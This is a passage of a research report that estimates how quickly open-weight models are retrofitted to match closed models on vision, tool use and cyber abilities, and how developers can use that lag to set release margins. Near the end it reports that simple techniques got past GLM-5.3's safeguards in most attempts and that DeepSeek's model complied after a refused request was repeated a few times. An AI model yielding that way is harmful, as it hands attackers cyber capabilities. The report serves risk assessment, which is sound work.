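|---|---|---|
| New encoder, trained together with the language model | 48.6 | 49.3 |
| Vision-only parameters inside the first eight layers | 50.1 | 49.2 |
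| No encoder | 39.8 | 45.4 |
| Ready-made encoder | 43.5 | – |

Starting late made no measurable difference in the first two rows, where the scores were within a point of each other, and the team treats gaps that small as ties. Without an encoder, starting late lowered the score by nearly six points. Twin models trained with about a sixth less compute scored 48.9, 49.2 and 44.8, so the comparison doesn't depend much on the exact budget.

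The last row is the closest to a community retrofit, because builders such as the LLaVA team start with an encoder that someone else trained. It scored five points below the new encoder. A text-only model scored about 28 when the team gave it blank pictures, so five points is about a quarter of the gain from vision. When the language model was also trained from scratch, the ready-made encoder did about as well as a new one. The team suspects that a finished language model, which already relies on text, has trouble reshaping the features of an encoder that misses fine detail.

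Tuning also mattered. Tripling the ready-made encoder's learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the encoder, raised the score from 43.5 to 46.1. Raising the rate tenfold lowered the score to 42.9, and cutting it to 0.3 times the original lowered the score to 38.8. The first retrofit of a new backbone may therefore score well below what the same parts could achieve, and some of the lag is time builders spend finding the right settings.

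The late starters in this experiment also spent a lot of compute on vision training, a quarter of each model's lifetime total, whereas LLaVA trained its 110B model in 18 hours. In a shorter experiment from the same paper, with a sixth of the compute, starting late lowered scores much more. The model scored 42.5 when images arrived at the first step, but between 34.4 and 35.1 when they arrived after 25%, 50% or 75% of training, so the length of the delay made little difference. Every version was trained on the same number of images. The longer experiment probably avoided this loss because it had several times as much image training in which to recover.

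*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), from a team at Meta and Oxford, also found that the later a model started training on images, the lower nearly all its visual scores were. Each model trained on a trillion tokens, of which the first 0 to 800 billion were text only. However, images and their captions made up only half of the remaining tokens, so the model that started on images last got 100 billion tokens of them, while the one that started first got 500 billion. The smaller amount of visual training data could explain much of the drop.

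To see what happened inside the models, the team gave each one the same 200-billion-token continuation after different amounts of text. The more text a model had been trained on beforehand, the less active its image-processing parameters were and the less attention it paid to the image, an effect the team calls "vision laziness".

In an earlier study, *Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?*, Keh, Mercat and colleagues (2025) copied a 1.4-billion-parameter model at several stages of its text training, which ran to 4.3 trillion tokens. They trained each copy on the same further 28 billion tokens, a tenth of them image captions. Visual scores improved with every extra stage of text training until it was 80% complete, then fell by about 2 points for the finished model.

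The studies disagree partly because they held different factors constant. In the Meta and Oxford study, late starters had less image training. In the study by Keh and colleagues, early starters had hardly learned to use language, and the model that began with images had seen only 28 billion tokens in all. The drop between 80% and 100% may come from the training schedule, since the team had to raise the learning rate again for the finished model. A retrofitter has to do the same, so the loss applies to retrofits whatever its exact cause. A retrofitter can start from the 80% stage only if the developer has published those weights.

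Native training on images also takes extra compute. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a model trained on text and images needs 4.7% more compute than a text-only model to predict text equally well when there is one image token for every ten text tokens. The increase is 9.8% with two image tokens and 16.9% with three.

### What such small models can show

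These experiments can separate the effect of adding vision late from differences in data, size, budget and design, which comparisons between published models can't do. They show that late vision can match early vision, at least at a modest level of performance and with enough training.

They are much less informative about frontier models:

- The late-start experiment used only the 1.7B model. The team compared designs on models of up to 6.4 billion parameters, but those had vision from the start. The Meta and Oxford team reports that its findings on early vision also held in models of 13.5 billion parameters, but Qwen3-235B, the backbone of the largest InternVL3.5, is about 17 times bigger than those.
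- Small models can barely do the tests on which GPT-4V stayed ahead longest. One 1.7B model with vision from the start scored 27.7 on MMMU, where guessing scores about 22.
- The training images were small and came one at a time with a caption. GPT-4V's largest lead over LLaVA-NeXT was on questions with several images in sequence, which this experiment doesn't cover.

Adding vision late could well be a bigger disadvantage at the frontier. The Meta and Oxford team argues that a stronger language model is better at answering from the wording of the question, so it has less need to use the image. GPT-5 resisted misleading images better than InternVL3.5 did, which is consistent with this argument, but GPT-5 may simply be the better model. InternVL2 beat GPT-4V on MM-Vet v2, which suggests that adding vision late doesn't severely limit performance on general tests, though both models are from 2023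 and 2024.

### Answers borrowed from the native model

Some retrofits, such as LLaVA-NeXT and ToolLLaMA, were trained on answers from the model that their builders wanted to match. Measuring how much this helps would require training the same retrofit with and without those answers, and the dated record contains no such pair.

Similar open models without tool training completed none of ToolLLaMA's test tasks, so training on solved tasks clearly mattered. The comparison doesn't show that the solutions had to come from ChatGPT, and Salesforce later produced its training examples with open models alone.

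For vision, the measured effect of text written by a model is small, though the test was narrow. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* pretrained one encoder on original web captions and another on captions rewritten by Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The finished models scored 33.2 with the original captions and 33.9 with the rewritten ones, or 28.7 and 29.2 with half the training. LLaVA recommends a stage of training on high-quality captions, and used its own LLaVA-NeXT-34B to write them. Neither project needed a closed model.

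When builders rely on a closed model's answers, the lag depends on when the public can use that model. Outsiders had no easy way to collect GPT-4V's answers in bulk until OpenAI opened it to developers on 6 November 2023. LLaVA-NeXT came out 85 days later. Nearly every native model in the record was on general sale, so the record has little evidence about models released only to a few vetted partners. Rivals would know the ability was possible but couldn't collect examples of it, so the lag counted from the restricted launch would probably be longer. As open models become better sources of training answers, access to closed models should matter less, except for abilities that no open model has yet.

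### Compute and demand

Compute was not a serious obstacle for retrofits like LLaVA's. Even the 110B version took about 2,300 processor-hours, or roughly $4,600 at $2 per processor-hour. A university group could train it by borrowing 128 processors for a day.

This would change if matching the frontier required vision training on the scale of the late-start experiment, where the added training used a third as much compute as all the text training before it. Only a few companies could pay for that with a frontier-sized backbone, and they might prefer to train their own model.

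Demand is harder to measure because nobody records the retrofits that people decided not to build, but timing offers some clues. Developers added vision to Llama 3 and gpt-oss-20b within weeks of their release, whereas extending context windows lost much of its appeal once new open models came with long ones. Developers seem to act quickly when a strong model lacks something people want, and to move on once new models include it.

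Like long context, vision may be becoming something developers build in from the start. Moonshot trained the image encoder of Kimi K3 together with the language model, and Google's Gemma 4 takes in images without a separate encoder. If the estimates by Wu and colleagues hold for larger models, leaving vision out reduces a developer's compute only modestly, so text-only releases may become rarer.

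An open native release gives users the ability sooner, but it also leaves builders little reason to improve retrofits, so the retrofits may never catch up. The shortage of measured retrofits in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that retrofitting has become harder. If the strongest open model of 2027 lacked vision, builders would again have a reason to add it. The roughly three months they typically needed in 2024 after getting the backbone would then be a better guide to the wait than the recent lack of results.

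| Cause | Effect on the catch-up lag | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger open backbone | Shortens it, mostly on tests of knowledge and reasoning | Fairly strong: one recipe on eight backbones, and the dated cases agree |
| Starting vision after text training | Lengthens it, by less if the retrofit gets a lot of image training | Moderate: controlled experiments, but mostly on models of under 3 billion parameters (the largest had 13.5 billion) and with conflicting results |
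| Poorly chosen encoder or training settings | Lengthens it until builders find better ones | Moderate: one setting moved the score by seven points in a single small model |
| Training on the native model's answers | Probably shortens it once the public can use the native model | Weak: common practice, but no retrofit trained both with and without them |
| Open models good enough to write training data | Probably shortens it and makes access to closed models matter less | Moderate for tool use, weak for vision |
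| Compute | Little effect on cheap retrofits; lengthens it if vision needs a large share of lifetime compute | Moderate: builders' own figures for cheap retrofits, extrapolation for expensive ones |
| Open native releases | Lengthen it or leave the gap open, while shortening the wait for the ability itself | Weak to moderate: the timing fits, but nobody has measured demand |

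## Using the lag to set a release margin

A developer can't control when a rival publishes a stronger backbone or how badly people want a retrofit, but it does choose what to test before its own weights go out. The record of lags can guide that choice in four steps:

1. Name the ability that would make the release dangerous.
2. Find out how long a native model has had it.
3. Estimate the chance that a retrofit will match the native model within the period the risk assessment covers.
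4. If that chance is too high to ignore, add the ability before release and repeat the safety tests on the result.

The ability in step 1 has to be narrow enough to test. Tse and colleagues recommend looking for "bottleneck capabilities", the ones that most directly determine whether a harm can happen. For a text model with extensive knowledge of attacking computer networks, the bottleneck may be the ability to run tools for hundreds of steps without losing track of the task.

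The most capable user's ability to add to the model matters more than a typical user's. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can modify a model and publish the new version, which ordinary users then download.

In step 2, the developer counts from the date the public could first use the native model. If a retrofit has already matched that model on the chosen test, the developer can skip step 3 and treat the ability as available.

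### The chance of a match within the assessment period

Let a be the number of months since the native model's release and h the number of months the assessment looks ahead. S(t) is the share of gaps still open after t months, from the Kaplan-Meier estimate. Then

chance = (S(a) − S(a + h)) / S(a)

The numerator is the share of all gaps that close between month a and month a + h. Dividing by S(a) limits the calculation to gaps that last at least until month a, because the developer already knows that this one is still open.

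Suppose a closed model gained the ability three months ago and the assessment covers the next six months. S(3) is 80.8% and S(9) is 32.4%, so the chance is (80.8 − 32.4) / 80.8, or 60%. Here are the results for other ages and periods:

| Age of the native model | Match within 3 months | Within 6 months | Within 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just released | 19% | 41% | 68% |
| 3 months | 27% | 60% | 73% |
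| 6 months | 45% | 64% | 100% |

The 100% figure is an artefact of having too few cases to justify certainty. Only two gaps remained in the count after 9.2 months, and both closed at 14.7 months, so the curve drops to zero there.

The other figures are rough too. The 95% interval for S(6) runs from about 34% to 85%, so the chance of a match within six months of a native release could be from 15% to 66%. The estimate also pools vision, long context and tool use, and it assumes that the causes of the lag stay as they were in 2023 to 2025. Even a 15% chance is high if the harm is serious.

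The chance that an open retrofit will match a native model in the next three months rises from 19% to 45% as the native model ages. An ability that has stayed closed for half a year may therefore soon spread to open models. Long context is a possible exception, since open retrofits may never close some of the gaps.

### Planning by the average or by the early quartile

A developer who prefers to plan with a single number of months could use the average lag or the early quartile. The average lag is 7.7 months, the area under the Kaplan-Meier curve. The early quartile is the time by which a quarter of the gaps have closed.

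| Wait for a retrofit | New ability | Ability already 3 months old |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 7.7 months | 6.1 months |
| Median | 7.3 months | 5.8 months |
| Early quartile | 4.2 months | 2.7 months |

The average for the older ability is more than 4.7 months (7.7 − 3) because the shortest gaps have already closed and are no longer counted.

In the six-month example, a developer who plans by the average expects the retrofit in 6.1 months, just after the assessment period ends, and skips the test, even though the chance of a match within the period is 60%. The two gaps of 14.7 months pull the average up, but they are weak evidence of how soon a retrofit could come. A developer who plans by the early quartile would run the test even if the assessment covered only three months.

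The quartile is the better guide because skipping a necessary test is a much worse mistake than running an unnecessary one. An unnecessary test wastes a little time and some computing, perhaps only a few thousand dollars' worth for a retrofit like LLaVA's, but a developer can't make up for a skipped test once other people have copies of the model.

Planning by the earliest quarter of gaps rather than the earliest tenth is a judgement about how bad the harm would be. For the worst harms, a developer might plan by the earliest tenth, which had closed within 1.1 months. In practice, that means always running the test.

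### The delay for this particular backbone

S(t) tracks the first match on any backbone. A developer deciding whether to publish a particular model also needs the retrofit delay for that model and some idea of whether the retrofitted model would be good enough to matter.

If open models stronger than the new one already exist, the first retrofit to match the native model will probably use one of them, and the formula gives a fair estimate. If the new model is the strongest open one so far, the few successful retrofits with known dates suggest a wait of about three months from its release, and the formula's 41% chance of a match within six months would be much too low.

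The formula doesn't apply once the gap has closed. A community retrofit had already matched GPT-4o's MMMU score before OpenAI released gpt-oss, so the relevant figure for gpt-oss was the retrofit delay, which was less than a month.

| Situation at release | Best estimate of the wait |
|---|---|
| Gap open, and stronger open backbones exist | The formula |
| Gap open, and this is the strongest open backbone | About three months from its release |
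| Gap already closed on another backbone | Days to weeks |

### From a chance to a margin in points

The invented model from the start of this report scores 45 on a test where a score of 60 would make it too dangerous to publish, so its margin is 15 points. The developer estimates a 60% chance that someone will retrofit tool use within six months, so it adds tool use itself and repeats the test. The model now scores 57, which leaves a margin of 3 points.

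The model will score about 57 if somebody builds the retrofit and stay at 45 if nobody does, so it would be a mistake to multiply the 12-point gain by the 60% chance and conclude that about 8 points remain. The developer can use the 60% chance to decide whether to count the gain, but needs a test to measure how large the gain is.

A three-point margin is probably too small, because outsiders may do better than the developer did in a short test. Better software alone more than doubled ToolLLaMA's pass rate.

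Z.AI's GLM models show how much further training can add to one base model. According to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, the company built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, with more training tasks and more computing power. It launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, about two months after GLM-5.2, and reported these scores:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
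|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (developing attacks on known flaws) | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved on a two-hour budget | 29 | 105 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 4.6 | 28.3 |

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated GLM-5.2 as released and judged that it was probably the most cyber-capable open model at the time, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. A 20-point margin on ExploitBench set in June would have disappeared by August.

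These are Z.AI's own figures, and Z.AI knew the model better than any outsider could. Few groups could repeat the work, but GLM-5.2's weights were public, so another large company could have tried. The CyberGym row also shows why a margin in points needs a test on which scores can still rise substantially, because a model that already scores 77% can gain at most 23 points, however much more dangerous it becomes.

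### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI gave it extra training that came close to step 4. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, this training covered biology and cybersecurity and let the model practise with tools. The team simulated an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

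On average, the strengthened gpt-oss scored below o3, OpenAI's closed reasoning model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level at which its safety policy requires stronger protection. Even the most dangerous version of gpt-oss that OpenAI could make therefore had a margin, and the company cited the results as one reason for releasing the model. The margin was narrower on a set of outside biology tests, where the strengthened model did about as well as o3.

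The exercise is the best public example of measuring a margin against what others might do later. A developer could go further by listing possible additions in advance, including vision, and using the lag record to estimate how soon each is likely to arrive.

### What safety frameworks ask for

Many AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will measure and limit severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 study by the non-profit SaferAI, argues that the danger thresholds in these frameworks should include safety margins because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly. It scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%.

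All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A release margin is a distance from a threshold, so a company without a measurable threshold can't calculate one. This weakness is more basic than the thin treatment of later enhancements, for which one company scored 25%, and may matter more.

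SaferAI graded what companies promise in their documents, and companies may do more or less than they promise. The scores are still useful to outsiders, who usually have no other evidence.

Most frameworks also require a company to have safeguards of a certain strength in place if a model's abilities cross a threshold. Nobody can strengthen the safeguards on published weights, so the decision to release them has to allow for all later growth in the model's abilities.

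Tse and colleagues, whose framework for open models appeared in November 2026, come closest to building this in. They sort releases into three zones:

- In the green zone, a developer can publish the weights, provided that the risk is acceptable for the base model and also for versions that others might make from it.
- In the yellow zone, it should restrict or stage the release, for example by giving access to vetted researchers first.
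- In the red zone, it should suspend the release. If a model turns out to belong there after publication, only society at large can respond.

Under this rule, the score that counts for the hypothetical model is 57, its score with tool use added. The framework calls for a new test after changes to tools or agent abilities. Because outsiders make those changes after release, the developer can meet this requirement only by making the likely changes itself and testing the model before release.

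A staged release that starts with hosted access can expose misuse of the abilities a model already has, but it gives no warning of what retrofitters will do, because nobody can attach an image encoder to a model they can't download. Z.AI, for example, offered GLM-5.3 through its own services on 14 August and, according to My Big Plunge, planned to publish the weights about two weeks later. Tse and colleagues also mention controlled downloads for approved users, which would let a developer ask a few skilled teams to try the likely retrofits while it can still call off the wider release.

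### How long a cyber ability stays closed

The retrofit record covers general abilities. For a dangerous one, the best-measured example is hacking, where AISI and Epoch AI have both compared open and closed models in 2026:

| Test | Open model | Closest closed model | Open model behind by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
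| AISI, simulated company network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, simulated company network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's short tasks each test a single skill, from beginner to expert level. The simulated network requires a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Open models were further behind on the network than on the short tasks, though AISI treats that result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them.

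Epoch's estimate of the lag for open models is longer than AISI's, partly because AISI measured the time between release dates, while Epoch counted back from October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind Epoch's estimate: 160 for GLM-5.3, 157 for GPT-5.4 from March and 162 for GPT-5.5 from April. If Z.AI published the weights at the end of August as planned, the lag at release was about four to six months, which is within AISI's range. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

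AISI cautioned in July that its results couldn't predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Mythos Preview was a hard case because Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis from Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, that GLM-5.3 was now similarly strong at building complete attacks. It still trailed Mythos Preview by five points on Epoch's index.

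The gap looks wider on harder tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint AISI and CAISI test in which Kimi K3, an open model, beat GLM-5.2 but fell far behind the leading American models at developing attacks on Chrome. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, citing WIRED, reports tests by the company Vals in which an open DeepSeek model met 73% of its objectives in simulated networks and a restricted OpenAI model met 81%. In the harder of the two scenarios, which required moving from one company's network into another's, the DeepSeek model met 21 of 31 objectives and the OpenAI model met 27. A developer should pick the test that most resembles the harm it wants to prevent, because the same open model can look nearly level on one test and months behind on another.

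These are gaps for open models in general, not retrofit lags, but they limit how long one developer's release can make much difference. Suppose a closed model gained a cyber ability three months ago, and some company will publish an open model with the same ability by month seven, four months from now. A community retrofit would make the ability public sooner only if it came before then, and the formula gives a 27% chance of that. The chance is higher if the developer's own model would be the strongest open backbone.

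Those months are valuable to defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that the companies with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. According to a study described in a post that Mediafax reproduces, 13 of those companies disclosed about 120% more flaws than Chinese technology firms without access, but only about 40% more than a group of large firms outside China. The second comparison is probably fairer, and 40% is still a considerable gain from a few months' head start.

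### Whether only added risk counts

Many people in the industry would object to this whole way of setting a margin. They would say that if a malicious user can already get the same help elsewhere, a new release does no extra harm, whatever it scores. The usual term for this extra harm is marginal risk, which Zhang defines as how much a model increases risk beyond what is already within reach. Tse and colleagues accept the principle where the existing alternative is cheap and easy to get, and OpenAI relied on it for gpt-oss.

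The objection is sound for other open models, because withholding a model protects nobody if anyone can download another that does the same thing. OpenAI found that on most biology tests, an existing open model already scored at or near the level gpt-oss reached before the extra training.

The argument that a release adds little risk because another model already offers the same ability is much weaker when that model is closed, because its developer can restrict it later. For example, a company might publish weights in January on these grounds, and in March the closed model's developer might see abuse and cut off access. The published weights would then be the only unrestricted source of the ability. The release, which added almost no risk in January, would now account for all of it, and the company could not take the weights back.

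Evidence from 2026 suggests that safeguards on closed models are harder to get past than those on open models. This weakens one defense of the objection, which is that attackers can get past closed models' safeguards and so have the ability anyway. OpenAI took that possibility seriously enough to compare gpt-oss with a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, as a stand-in for what attackers might get out of o3. But Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts with simple techniques, and the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards switched on. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, so that result needs independent support. AISI provides some, having found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. When DeepSeek's model refused a task, repeating the request a few times was enough.

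Price also affects access, because an open model that only equals a closed one can let an attacker try many more times for the same money. A run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with the closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Vals found a similar difference, at $2 to $3 per attempt for DeepSeek and $17 to $46 for the OpenAI model.

Zhang notes that the comparison depends on a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish. OpenAI gave extra training to gpt-oss but not to the rival open models, and acknowledged that it had therefore underestimated the rivals' worst-case capabilities. It probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added beyond them.

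For retrofits, the baseline should be the best open backbone. Tse and colleagues suggest lighter checks for releases well below the best closed models, but such a release can still be the best backbone retrofitters have ever had. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 fits that description, and two months later the same base model scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench.

Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases, so even a series of correct comparisons can lead to a bad result. SaferAI found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards slip together. If developers allow each release to score three points above the best open model so far, ten such releases raise the open frontier by 30 points, even though each one looked harmless. A fixed danger threshold prevents this, but developers will sometimes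 hold back a model when anyone can already download one with the same abilities.
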